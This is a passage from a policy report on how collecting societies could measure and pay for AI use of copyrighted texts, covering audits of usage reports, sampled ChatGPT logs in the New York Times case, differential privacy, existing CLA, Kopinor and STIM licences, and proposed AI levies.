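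A real pot would have many more claimants. If 1 billion points shared $10 million, one fake display would earn 3 cents. Faking displays would still be attractive if a program could ask questions for almost nothing. VG WORT's flat payments limit this kind of fraud in a way that purely proportional shares do not.

The society could cap each publisher's payment, exclude automated traffic, or count a text only once per user per day. It would need the AI company's help, because only the company can see which accounts ask the questions. But the company would owe the same fee whether or not one publisher cheated the others. Bots waste computing power, so the company has some reason to block them, but it might ignore a few thousand plausible questions. The licence would have to require the company to look for such questions.

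An AI company that pays for each use may report too few uses. Langer found that SPUR's July draft provided an independent check on only one of the five events, retrieval. The publisher's server can record the same request as the AI company, and a shared code can link the two records, as OpenAttribution's *Glossary* explains. For the other four events, the publisher has to trust the AI company's reports. According to SPUR's draft, even a cryptographic signature would prove only who sent a report, not that it was true or complete.

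David Buttle, one of the standard's main architects, told Langer that publishers should negotiate audit rights and let intermediaries check the figures. He pointed to online advertising, where fraud fell as independent verification became routine. In autumn 2026 SPUR set up a technical committee on how publishers can confirm AI companies' reports, according to a press release by one of its members, FuzeBox AI (2026).

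An auditor could check displayed citations without seeing the company's logs. It would ask questions from ordinary accounts, save the answers and look for each citation in the usage report. If the company left out 1% of citations at random, checking 300 citations would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. The auditor would need to keep its accounts secret, because a dishonest company could report those conversations in full and still leave out citations from others.

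Groundings without citations are much harder to check this way. A publisher could put an unusual but harmless detail in an article and ask the chatbot about it. If the chatbot repeated the detail, it had probably used the article or a copy of it. This test would catch some missing reports, but it couldn't verify a total of 6,000. An auditor would need access to the company's systems to compare the reports with the prompts the model received.

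A publisher also can't check its share from its own records alone. B may know that Scout displayed its articles 2,000 times, but its payment also depends on everyone else's points. The society therefore needs an auditor who can see the whole count, even if each publisher sees only its own part.

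## Could sampled conversations replace surveys, and at what cost to privacy?

A collecting society could survey chatbots much as it surveys photocopiers. It would draw a random sample of conversations, record which works the chatbot retrieved, quoted or closely paraphrased in each, and scale up the results. Teachers would not have to fill in forms, because the AI company already stores the conversations. But a person or program would have to go through people's private conversations.

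### Designing the sample

The society first needs a sampling frame, the list from which it draws the sample. Ideally, the frame would include every conversation in the period, but it may lack deleted chats and those on business accounts. If lawyers mostly use business accounts, a sample drawn only from consumer chats will undercount the use of legal publishers' texts, however large it is.

The society can then divide the frame into groups, called strata, and sample some more heavily than others. Suppose a company has 1 billion conversations in a month and its chatbot searched the web in 200 million of them. The society samples 1 million of these, or 1 in 200, and 200,000 of the other 800 million, or 1 in 4,000. If 500 of the sampled conversations with a web search used a newspaper's articles, the society estimates 100,000 uses. If it finds two quotations from a novel in the sampled conversations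 without a search, it estimates 8,000, although by chance it could easily have found none or four. Separate strata for small languages would ensure that the sample includes enough conversations in them.

Reading a sample of 20 million conversations at one minute each would take 333,000 hours, or almost 200 years of full-time work. Software would therefore have to do the matching, and people would check a small part of it.

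Retrieved texts are the easiest to match because the system can log which ones it retrieved. For quotations, the software looks for runs of words that also appear in the repertoire. A minimum of six words will flag stock phrases such as "at the end of the day", while a minimum of 30 will miss most short quotations. Paraphrases are harder still. The software can compare meanings and pass likely pairs to a person or an AI judge, but two newspapers that reported the same council vote may match an answer equally well.

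### How 20 million ChatGPT logs reached the publishers

A lawsuit in New York has already tested parts of this design. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and courts later combined its case with about a dozen similar ones before Judge Sidney Stein. The news publishers wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT gave their articles to users.

OpenAI (2025) told the court that it compresses old conversations and can then search them only by limited details, such as the date. To find every mention of *The New York Times*, it would have to decompress billions of conversations. OpenAI and the publishers therefore agreed to use a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million and finally accepted OpenAI's figure of 20 million. In August 2025 the publishers selected nearly 20 million from a list that showed only limited details,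 such as the date.

OpenAI and the publishers then disagreed about who should read the sample. OpenAI offered to search it and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' articles, but the publishers wanted all 20 million. By the publishers' own estimate, between 0.001% and 0.006% of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200, would qualify under OpenAI's offer.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang sided with the publishers in an *Order* of 7 November 2025. Wang relied on a court order restricting how the parties could use the logs and on de-identification (removing names and other identifying details). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) mentions a third safeguard, cutting the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million. It also reports that Wang thought unrelated conversations could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein upheld the decision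 in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

De-identification was slow. By late October 2025 OpenAI had spent two and a half months preparing the logs, and OpenAI (2025) said in a letter of 14 November it would need until the end of the month. It delivered them in December with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed on 22 January 2026. The publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), said some redactions still covered their names and web domains, which made their articles harder to find. A collecting society would have the same difficulty, because software that removes people's names can also remove an author's byline.

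### The privacy objections

OpenAI pointed out that people use ChatGPT to write intimate letters, ask about their immigration status and manage their money, and argued that removing names does not guarantee anonymity. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two *New York Times* reporters identified one user from the searches. A long conversation about a job, a town and an illness could be at least as revealing. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) called the disclosure "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a US district court.

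The publishers replied in a letter that the privacy argument was a "pretext" for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that AI companies wouldn't collect all this data if they really cared about privacy.

OpenAI had an interest in keeping the logs to itself, but the AOL example is still a good argument. A collecting society would also need a new sample every year, while the publishers needed one for only a single lawsuit.

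The society might not need whole conversations, though. Under a fixed fee, it only has to know each work's share of the uses, so it could accept something like OpenAI's offer to search the conversations first. If the fee depended on the number of uses, the society would have more reason to want the full sample.

### What 24 matches can tell a society

OpenAI's expert searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim copying, or 0.00012%. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) adds that the publishers' experts got similarly low rates, from 0.000002% to 0.00011%. The longest passages that the brief mentions had 29 and 43 words. (The lowest rate would be less than half a conversation in 20 million, so that expert presumably searched a larger set.)

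The 24 matches are enough for a rough estimate of the total. If the sample represented 20 billion conversations, each match would stand for 1,000 cases of verbatim copying, or 24,000 in all. Allowing for chance, the true number would probably be between 15,000 and 36,000. But 24 matches are far too few to use for dividing money among works. The publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million-article copyright case* (Rijo, 2026). Even if every match came from a different work, more than 99.999% of the works would earn nothing.

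In earlier arguments about sampling, OpenAI had relied on Cochran's formula, a standard way to calculate sample size. Roughly 9,600 records are enough to measure something that happens in about half of all conversations to within one percentage point, but measuring something that happens in one conversation in a million to within 10% of its true value takes about 384 million. By that standard, 20 million conversations are far more than needed to measure common uses but far too few for rare ones.

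The publishers also object to the sample itself. In their July 2026 motion, News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations they had selected, partly because it kept deleting logs and partly because of a processing error. They say this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved texts from the web. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, and their lawyer accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI answered in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

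The replacements alone probably cannot explain the low count. Even if the missing tenth had contained verbatim copying at ten times the rate of the rest, the total would have been about 46 instead of 24. It is harder to judge the effect of the billions of conversations that the publishers say OpenAI deleted or compressed earlier, because those were never available for sampling.

If the sample included too few conversations in which the chatbot retrieved texts, any bill based on the number of retrievals would be too low. Money would also shift from newspapers to novelists, whose books a chatbot is more likely to draw on from its training data.

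### What a verbatim match misses

The count also depends on how well OpenAI blocks verbatim copying. The company trains its models to refuse requests for verbatim copies and has added safeguards against accidental ones, so the 24 cases are those that got past these measures. A better filter could reduce the count to zero while ChatGPT used the articles just as much. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

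Verbatim matching cannot detect paraphrase. Suppose a local newspaper reports: "The council voted on Tuesday to close three of the town's five libraries by April." A chatbot retrieves the article and answers: "After a council vote, three of five libraries will shut before the end of April." The two sentences never share more than two words in a row. The answer depends entirely on the newspaper's reporting, but a search for quotations would find nothing. It would also miss anything the model learned in training and expressed in new words.

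OpenAI argues that this is how copyright should work, because nobody owns facts. The low count is therefore fairly good evidence that ChatGPT seldom repeats the publishers' wording to users, at least in the logs that survive, but very weak evidence of how useful the articles were. The authors in the related books case have a similar complaint. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026) reports that OpenAI found text from their books in at most 0.00007% of logs, or about 14 in 20 million, but that the authors also object to ChatGPT's summaries.

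Both sides also tried to make the models reproduce articles. OpenAI's expert asked the models about 710 randomly chosen works and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. Experts for three of the publisher groups used over 250 million prompts, some on models the public cannot use, and by OpenAI's account extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works. Such experiments test what a model has memorised, but they can't replace a sample of real conversations because they don't show what users ask for.

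The publishers' main legal argument, that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them is fair use, does not depend on the 24 matches. They made this argument to the court in October, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Stein had not yet decided the question when Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reported that the judge had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, considers training probably fair use but thinks that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. If Stein took that view, a collecting society would most need to count the conversations that the publishers say are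 missing from the sample.

### What each method reveals about people

School surveys collect very little personal information. A form might show that a teacher copied a chapter on bereavement, but it doesn't show which pupil needed it, and the society can leave the teacher's name off the form.

A counting pixel tracks individual readers more closely. The Swiss society ProLitteris uses the same Kantar system as VG WORT. T4D's *Cookies and Reporting of Access Figures* describes the session cookie used on one participating website. The cookie contains a random session ID, its origin and how long it lasts. T4D says it uses only anonymised network addresses. The session ID doesn't name anyone, but it can link the pages one person opens during a visit. If someone later connects those pages to a name, a series of articles about HIV tests could reveal private information about the reader.

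T4D's visitors can refuse the cookie by changing their browser settings, but the EU's ePrivacy directive generally requires a website to get consent before it stores or reads information on a visitor's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the visitor has requested. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Planet49* case that a box ticked in advance is not valid consent, and that the rule applies even if the information isn't personal data. Some national authorities allow simple audience measurement without consent, so whether a counting pixel needs consent can vary by country.

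Differences in consent rates can distort the count. Suppose two articles each have 2,000 readers, and their websites load VG WORT's mark only for readers who agree. If 10% refuse on one site and 40% on the other, the system counts 1,800 and 1,200 views. If payment requires at least 1,500 views, only the first article earns anything.

| Method | What the society or its contractor receives | What it could reveal | Price of protecting people |
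|---|---|---|---|
| School survey | Title, pages and number of copies | What a teacher copied | Almost none |
| Counting pixel | Page address and session ID | What one visitor read | Views lost when readers refuse |
| Retrieval report without the question | The text used and the time | A rough idea of the subject | Less evidence of how the chatbot used the text |
| Sampled conversation | Everything the user and chatbot wrote | Illnesses, legal trouble, an employer's secrets | Redaction, restricted access or less accurate counts |

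### Counting inside the company

The AI company could keep the conversations and do the matching itself. The society would supply its repertoire, and the company's software would compare the conversations with it. The company would then release only a total for each work. This avoids sending millions of private conversations to outsiders, but the society has to trust the company's software and its honesty.

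In the New York case, the news plaintiffs allege that OpenAI told the court it had no efficient way to search its logs when it had already built search tools and compiled 78 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI disputes this account. Relying on trust alone could lead to similar disputes, which a licence could avoid by specifying the logs, the software and the matching rules before the first payment.

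An independent auditor could then check the work. The company would fix its list of conversation numbers before the auditor chose the random numbers that determine the sample, so that it couldn't leave out awkward conversations after learning which ones the auditor would see. The auditor might read 2,000 conversations on the company's premises and compare them with the retrieved texts, which would take about 170 hours at five minutes each. If the software had handled 5% of these conversations wrongly, the auditor could estimate its error rate to within about one percentage point.

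Auditing a sample of 2,000 conversations is cheap, and it exposes only those conversations instead of all 20 million. It would confirm that the software works in general, but the sample would almost certainly contain nothing from a little-known author, so the auditor couldn't check that author's count.

Publishing only totals still leaves some privacy risk. Suppose a society reports weekly totals, and the count for a self-published guide to a rare disease rises from zero to one in the week that a colleague mentions asking a chatbot about test results. Anyone who heard the remark could reasonably guess that the colleague had asked about that disease. The society could withhold totals below ten, but then it could not show the guide's author how it had calculated the payment. If it also based payments on the published totals, the author would get nothing.

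### Adding noise to the counts

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, offers a more exact form of protection. The company adds a random number to each total before releasing it, so that nobody can be confident whether any one conversation was included. For every possible report, the method guarantees that

probability with the conversation ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × probability without it

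and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. The privacy parameter, ε, sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, *e*<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.105, so including a particular conversation can make any given report at most 10.5% more likely.

If each conversation can add only one use to one work's total, the company can achieve this by adding a random number to each total. The numbers come from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. Their standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the error, is √2/ε. When ε is 0.1, that is about 14 uses, whatever the true total is.

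| True number of uses | Typical error | Chance that the released count is zero or less |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 283% | 30% |
| 50 | 28% | 0.3% |
| 500 | 2.8% | Practically nil |
| 50,000 | 0.03% | Practically nil |

The limit of one use per conversation is severe. If an answer draws on three articles, the company must either count only one of them or add three times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 42. The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person, so someone with 50 conversations in the same report has a combined ε of 5, which is very weak protection (*e*<sup>5</sup> is about 148). To protect people properly, the company would have to limit how much each user can add to the report.

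Negative counts are also a problem because a society can't bill authors for them. It might treat them as zero, but the positive errors would remain, so a work that nobody used would be credited with five uses on average. A million unused works would be credited with 5 million uses in total, as many as 100 works with 50,000 real uses each.

The society could prevent this by paying only for released counts above 100. Only about 23 of the million unused works would then be paid by mistake. However, a work with 50 real uses would have just a 0.3% chance of payment, and one with five would have almost none. Raising ε to 1 would cut the typical error from 14 uses to 1.4 and allow a much lower threshold. But including a particular conversation could then make a given report up to 2.7 times as likely.

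Counting every conversation is more accurate than sampling. If a work is used 5,000 times in a year, a full count would be well above the noise added to protect privacy, but a sample of 1 in 1,000 conversations would include only about five uses. The company could add less noise if it kept secret which conversations were sampled, but the sampling error alone would still be about 45%. Software can count retrieved texts automatically, so a company that keeps the data on its own computers has little reason to sample them.

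As with influence scores, combining counts across works helps only rightsholders with many works. If a newspaper has 10,000 articles with five uses each, the company can release one total of about 50,000, which the noise barely changes. A novelist's only book, with five uses, would fall below the threshold almost every year.

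## What do today's collective AI licences measure and pay for?

Most collecting societies that license AI uses rely on much cruder evidence than sampled conversations. Some charge employers for the texts that staff put into prompts. Others sell permission to train a model for an agreed sum, and nobody measures how the finished model uses the texts. Four licences show the range, including one for music from the Swedish songwriters' society STIM.

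| Licence | What it permits | What sets the fee | Best evidence for dividing the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLA, for workplaces | Putting licensed texts into prompts | Number of professional staff and industry | Office surveys |
| CLA, for AI developers | Training, fine-tuning and retrieval | Negotiation | Records of files taken from a content store |
| Kopinor, for Norway's National Library | Training on older newspaper articles | A flat 45 million kroner a year | The library's list of texts |
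| STIM, for makers of music generators | Training on songs | Licence fees and a share of revenue | Attribution software |

### Texts that employees put into prompts

CLA's licence for businesses has covered prompts since 1 May 2025. For instance, an employee can copy an article into an AI tool and ask for a summary if the publisher takes part and the company has lawful access to the article. According to *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lawful access means that the company owns a paper copy, has bought or subscribed to the publication, or has found the text on a free website. The price depends on the company's industry and number of professional staff.

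The fee therefore doesn't rise with each prompt, but CLA still needs evidence to divide it. Prompts are easier to survey than training or retrieval because a person chose the text and can usually say what it was. CLA could ask office workers when they last gave an AI tool something written by someone else, what it was and how long it was. Ipsos asks Norwegians much the same questions about photocopying.

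Deciding how much a prompt should count is harder. If an employee prints a ten-page article for 30 colleagues, a survey records 300 pages. If the employee uploads it in a prompt and sends the same colleagues a summary, the survey records ten pages, although the summary may have replaced 30 readings. Counting every page equally would favour publications that people still print. CLA could give prompts more weight or reserve part of the fee for them, but no survey can determine the right weight or share.

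People would also forget some uses or never notice them. An assistant built into a word processor may read an open document, and the employee may not think of this as copying. The company's logs would record it, but a law firm's logs also contain a lot of confidential information about its clients.

Retrieval inside a company would be easier to count, because the software can log each document it fetches from the company's files. In written evidence to the UK Parliament, CLA promised a premium licence that would cover such retrieval.

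Some of this money can now cross borders, because CLA and Australia's Copyright Agency have agreed to include each other's works in their workplace licences for prompting. CLA (2026) calls this the first AI agreement between two members of the societies' international federation. An Australian author can earn something when a British office worker pastes one of their articles into a prompt, but only if the survey identifies the article.

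The American and German societies also began with use inside companies. CCC added internal AI uses to its annual business licence in July 2024, and VG WORT's members voted the same year to let it license AI use within companies and public authorities.

### A British training licence without a known buyer

Licensing the developers of AI models has proved slower. PLS and ALCS, the societies for British publishers and writers, agreed to a CLA licence in April 2025 (ALPSP, *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence*, 2025). CLA planned to launch it between July and September that year, but publishers could not opt in until March 2026.

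CLA has built an online content store for the licence. AI companies would pay to take texts from it for training or retrieval. Tobitt (2026), in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, reports that publishers of books, magazines, news and academic work can join, whether or not they belong to PLS.

The store would solve much of the matching problem that cost the *Bartz* administrator about $31 per work, because CLA would know the title and owner of each file before delivering it. Its delivery records would not show whether a developer trained a model on a file once, four times or never. The licence would have to require a usage report to establish that.

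CLA's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses* has an enquiry form instead of a price. CLA offers to tailor the permissions to each customer and to cover the customer against infringement claims by third parties. Its pages on the licence give no rule for distributing the fees or splitting them between authors and publishers. ALCS could not yet say what writers might earn, according to News Sniffer's *Collective licence to ensure UK authors get paid*, a saved copy of a *Guardian* story.

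It is also unclear how many rightsholders have agreed to be included in the AI licences. PLS represents over 4,500 publishers and ALCS over 125,000 writers, but a society's members may not all have joined its AI licence.

In March 2026 CLA was in "early discussions" with AI companies. Neither CLA nor PLS appears to have announced since then that any company has signed the licence. If none has, authors have received no money from it.

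Tom West, the chief executive of PLS, told Tobitt he expects buyers because websites are getting better at blocking crawlers, AI companies want to avoid lawsuits, and they need good human writing as the web fills with machine-made text. West thinks the licence will be most useful for niche publications that a company would otherwise have to track down one by one.

British law currently gives those companies little reason to buy a licence soon. In a case brought by the photo agency Getty, the High Court found that Stability AI's image generator was not an "infringing copy", because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. If that reasoning survives on appeal and applies to text, a company that trains its model abroad has less need for a British training licence. Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026) adds that in March 2026 the government dropped its plan for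 a text and data mining exception with an opt-out and said it no longer had a preferred option. Companies therefore can't tell whether a future law will require them to buy a licence.

### Norway's flat fee

Kopinor has sold a training licence, but to a state library. Under the National Library of Norway and Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), the library pays 45 million kroner (roughly €4 million) for 2026, rising each year with consumer prices. The library can use the text of newspaper articles more than a year old to train Norwegian and Sámi language models. The agreement excludes photographs, magazines and the specialist press.

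The library gives the models away under a free licence, and nobody has to count how people use them. The agreement rules out specialised models that could deliver news services, and the library has to look for breaches of its licence terms and stop them. These restrictions protect the newspapers' main business and require far less data than charging for each answer would.

The fee does not depend on which articles the library uses, either. The library chooses the publications for each model and must give Kopinor information about the dataset's contents so that the money can be divided, but the two sides left the details to a further agreement. Kopinor may so get something close to the kind of training inventory that commercial developers keep secret.

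Rightsholders can withdraw their works from future training. They can also list individual articles for removal, for instance because of defamation or privacy, and the library updates its collection every three months. Withdrawals don't affect the fee unless they leave a collection that no longer represents Norwegian newspapers in volume, language, genre and period. The library can then ask to renegotiate the fee or end the agreement.

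Neither side can end the agreement by ordinary notice before January 2028, so the library should pay at least 90 million kroner over the first two years. If the payments later stop, models already released will stay available for use without further payment to the newspapers.

The agreement also provides for an extended collective licence. If Norway's industrial property office approves Kopinor for this purpose, the library can use works by rightsholders whom Kopinor does not represent. The parties were not certain that the law covers this use. If it doesn't, they will split the cost of any claims from those rightsholders equally.

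The newspapers have now received the money. Kopinor paid out 263 million kroner in September 2026, including 45 million for AI training, according to Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere*. The 45 million equals the whole fee to the nearest million, so Kopinor seems to have deducted little or nothing.

*Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul* (Greger, 2026) reports that writers for the newspapers concerned can expect up to about 10,000 kroner each before Christmas. The publishers' association and the journalists' union agreed on these payments.

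If journalists qualify for payment by working at one of the newspapers today, the payments don't depend on who wrote the training texts. Every article in the collection is at least a year old, and *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* (2026), from the publishers' association Mediebedriftene, describes the content as historical. Suppose an old regional paper has 6 million archived articles and 20 journalists today, while a younger national paper has 1 million archived articles and 200 journalists. The regional paper's journalists would get 86% of the money if it were divided by archived articles, but 9% if it were divided by current journalists.

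Paying by current staff is crude, but it avoids the cost of tracing who wrote each article. If the archive held 30 million articles (an invented figure), each would earn 1.50 kroner, less than it would cost to find out who wrote an unsigned report in 1962.

Norwegian journalists are receiving cash because their union negotiated for it, but a licence does not guarantee such payments. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports on a paper that argues that fees for AI training go to rightsholders, who are often publishers and record labels.

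Kopinor and the library have also negotiated a licence for books, but it cannot start without funding. The government's 2027 budget pays for the second year of the newspaper licence but not for the book licence. In Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), the heads of Kopinor, the publishers' association and the non-fiction writers' association call it rather pointless to stop halfway. They argue that books supply long connected texts and complex reasoning that newspapers lack.

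The government's research project, Mímir, supports them only in part, because adding fiction seemed to make the models worse. Norwegian novelists therefore depend on both the state's budget and what its researchers choose to test.

### Software that traces songs

STIM launched its licence in September 2025, with the Stockholm start-up Songfox as its first customer. Licensees must use attribution software from an outside company, initially Sureel, to estimate which songs influenced each generated song. Songwriters' income can depend on those estimates as well as on whether their songs were in the training data.

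A STIM representative would not say whether other companies were about to sign, but described the framework as collective and not built around one start-up, according to Euronews' *Swedish music rights group signs licensing agreement with AI company*.

Zhang and colleagues found such estimates too imprecise to justify royalties for almost all the musicians they tested. To test Sureel's software in the same way, someone would have to retrain Songfox's model without particular songwriters' work and compare the results with Sureel's scores. This should be affordable for a small model. Leaving out 50 groups of songwriters, one at a time, with five runs for each group, would take 250 training runs.

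If a company owes STIM a fixed percentage of its revenue and trains only on STIM's repertoire, it at least has no reason to manipulate the scores as Keating and colleagues did.

A society for texts would find STIM's requirement much harder to impose, because a general language model is trained on billions of documents, most of them outside any single society's repertoire. The developer would also have to let an outside company examine both the model and the corpus.

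### Why sales are rare

The Council of the EU (2025) published a questionnaire on AI and collective management. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) quotes the questionnaire's finding that licensing of AI training by collecting societies "remains rare in the EU". The societies' own use of AI services was also far from widespread, which may slow them down when they match a developer's files to their members' works.

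Societies and their allies mostly blame the AI companies. Ed Newton-Rex, who used to work at Stability AI, called licensing "a solved problem". He told a UK parliamentary committee that developers could have bought licences but "have chosen a different path" by scraping the web.

The Danish press publishers' society, DPCMO, is suing OpenAI. Rønde (2026), writing for the society in *A united Danish media industry takes OpenAI to court*, says that OpenAI declined meaningful negotiations and then refused to take part when the culture minister appointed a mediator in February 2025. DPCMO also says that OpenAI trained on Danish newspapers until at least the summer of 2024, and that Denmark had no text and data mining exception until the summer of 2023. If those dates are right, the exception cannot excuse copying done before it existed.

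Societies also say they lack information. Reema Selhi of DACS, the British visual artists' society, told the same committee that a society has to know which works a company used, and how, before it can set a fair fee. A committee member objected that collecting every web address would cost developers too much. Newton-Rex replied that developers already keep these records because they need them to train their next model.

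Selhi would accept confidential disclosure to the society, while Newton-Rex wants the information made public. A confidential list is enough for a society to divide money it has already collected, but an author deciding whether to sue or withdraw from a licence would need to see the list, or at least be able to search it.

A fee can be set without such a list, though. Norway's National Library agreed to a flat sum without one, and Yahoo pays the Internet Licensing Collective according to revenue. Developers' secrecy explains societies' difficulty in dividing money much better than it explains their failure to find buyers.

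Sceptics published by Wolters Kluwer object that a voluntary licence covers only people who know about it and choose to join, and that small and independent creators are the least likely to do so. The licence therefore leaves out some works, and their rightsholders could still sue the developer. Large AI companies can also negotiate directly with the biggest publishers, which weakens a collecting society's bargaining position.

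Inertia makes these gaps worse. Newton-Rex once ran an opt-out scheme at an AI company, and fewer than 10% of those eligible opted out, partly because they missed the email. If a tenth of ALCS's 125,000 members responded to any message, an opt-in licence would cover 12,500 writers and an opt-out licence would cover 112,500. Newton-Rex uses the low opt-out rate to argue that silence isn't consent, an objection that applies equally to a society's extended licence.

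In December 2025, Denmark's culture ministry approved the country's first extended collective licence for text and data mining and the use of works in AI tools (Foged, 2026, *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*). Spain's government, by contrast, proposed extended licences for AI training in late 2024 but withdrew the plan in January 2025 after creators objected.

Even a licence that nobody has bought can help American rightsholders argue in a fair use case that AI training harms the market for their works. *AI Licensing* (2025), a list kept by the American lobby group Copyright Alliance, presents existing deals as evidence of a growing licensing market. The two California judges who ruled on AI training in June 2025 did not accept lost training fees as market harm, but other courts may disagree.

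### Charging for what the law already allows

A society that does sell AI licences may be charging for uses that need no permission. Viveca Still, an adviser at Finland's finance ministry, questions in *Licensing works for AI* (2026) whether Nordic societies comply with EU law when they extend their licences to uses that copyright exceptions already permit. She accepts that the exceptions' exact scope is uncertain for training generative AI. But it seems clear to her that including protected content in an AI system's output requires permission, and that nobody needs permission for a use that an exception plainly covers.

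The argument relies on the EU's 2014 directive on collective management, which places duties on both sides of a licence:

- The society and the customer must negotiate in good faith and give each other the information they need.
- The society must use objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and its tariffs must be reasonable in relation to the economic value of the use.
- It must tell the customer how it set the tariff, and publish its standard contracts and tariffs.
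- The customer must report the relevant information it has about its uses, in an agreed or pre-established format.
- The society must pay rightsholders accurately, normally within nine months of the end of the financial year in which it collected the money.

The duty to publish covers only standard tariffs, so a society that negotiates every AI licence separately may have none to publish. The reporting duty helps authors more, because it gives a society grounds to ask a licensed developer for its training inventory or retrieval logs. It does not apply to a company without a licence.

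Suppose a society charges a company €100,000 for AI training, and €80,000 of that is for lawfully accessible texts whose owners have not opted out. If the text and data mining exception covers training on those texts, the company needed permission only for the uses that make up the other €20,000. Charging the full sum without explaining this would be hard to reconcile with good faith or with a tariff based on the value of the use.

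The argument became stronger in November, when *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) concluded that the exception can cover training and that the "three-step test" does not require a narrower reading. That test limits copyright exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its owner. Societies have a better case for charging for retrieval, which Szpunar treats as an online use when it draws on press publications.

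Libraries and researchers have a similar complaint. In *Apply AI?*, written for the campaign group Knowledge Rights 21, Wyber (2026) objects that people who already have lawful access to a text may need another licence or have to pay again to use AI on it, or may be forbidden by contract from doing so.

The Nordic societies do not appear to have published a reply to Still. They could argue that a blanket licence saves the customer from checking every text for an opt-out, and that this certainty is worth paying for while the courts disagree. That would justify charging something for the certainty, but not the full price of permissions the customer doesn't need.

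Extended licences are awkward to apply to authors outside the society. If such an author has not opted out of text and data mining, the text and data mining exception may already allow the training for free. If the author has opted out, the society would be selling permission on behalf of someone who has refused it. The author may have opted out only because they want to be paid, and an extended licence could then suit them well, but the society can't know this without asking.

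The distribution rule would have to make the same distinction. If customers paid only for works whose owners had opted out, but the society shared the money among every text in the corpus, it would pay some owners for uses that were free and leave less for those whose permission the customer needed. The society would need to know which works carried a valid opt-out on the day the developer copied them, which neither a survey nor an ordinary training inventory records.

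## Would a levy remove the need to measure each text?

With a levy, nobody would have to find out which works carried a valid opt-out when a developer copied them. The law would set a percentage, and every company selling AI in the territory would pay it. Training inventories and attribution scores would not affect the amount. Germany's private-copying levy on printers and other devices already works like this.

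The main argument for a levy is the cost of negotiating with rightsholders one by one. Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia argued in *Generative AI, Digital Constitutionalism and Copyright* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2023) that this would be hugely expensive and could leave developers with incomplete data. They proposed a paid exception to copyright, under which the law would permit training but make generative AI providers pay for it.

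Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, agrees that licensing is impractical but doubts that collective payment would work any better. He argues that a single work adds almost nothing to a corpus of trillions of tokens, so a licence is worth negotiating only with someone who has clear rights to a large collection. There are few such owners, and they don't have enough text. *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3. A collecting society could bring small owners together, but Sag points out that nobody can reliably trace which works influenced an answer. He expects such a society to pay the large rightsholders who already have deals and almost nobody else, making it more like a tax than like existing collective licensing.

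The experiments on attribution so far support Sag's view of tracing. But supporters of a levy want something like a tax. His argument shows that payment cannot follow use closely, which is also true of the levy on printers. It doesn't show that the money must go to large rightsholders, because that depends on the distribution rule. VG WORT's flat payments and its cap of 0.1% per author prevent the most popular writers from taking most of the money.

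### Open Future's plan for a European fund

The most detailed European plan comes from Open Future, a think tank that works on access to knowledge and digital resources. *Sharing the Value of AI training*, published on 10 November 2026, proposes that companies pay a percentage of their EU revenue from model access into a single EU fund. A company would have to pay if it commercially supplied access, on the EU market, to a model trained on publicly available content, wherever it was based and wherever it had trained the model.

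In return, rightsholders could no longer opt publicly available works out of training under the text and data mining exception. They could still keep works behind a paywall or another access control and license them separately. The levy would not apply to research, or to developing and releasing a model under an open-source licence, but a company that sold access to an open-source model would have to pay it.

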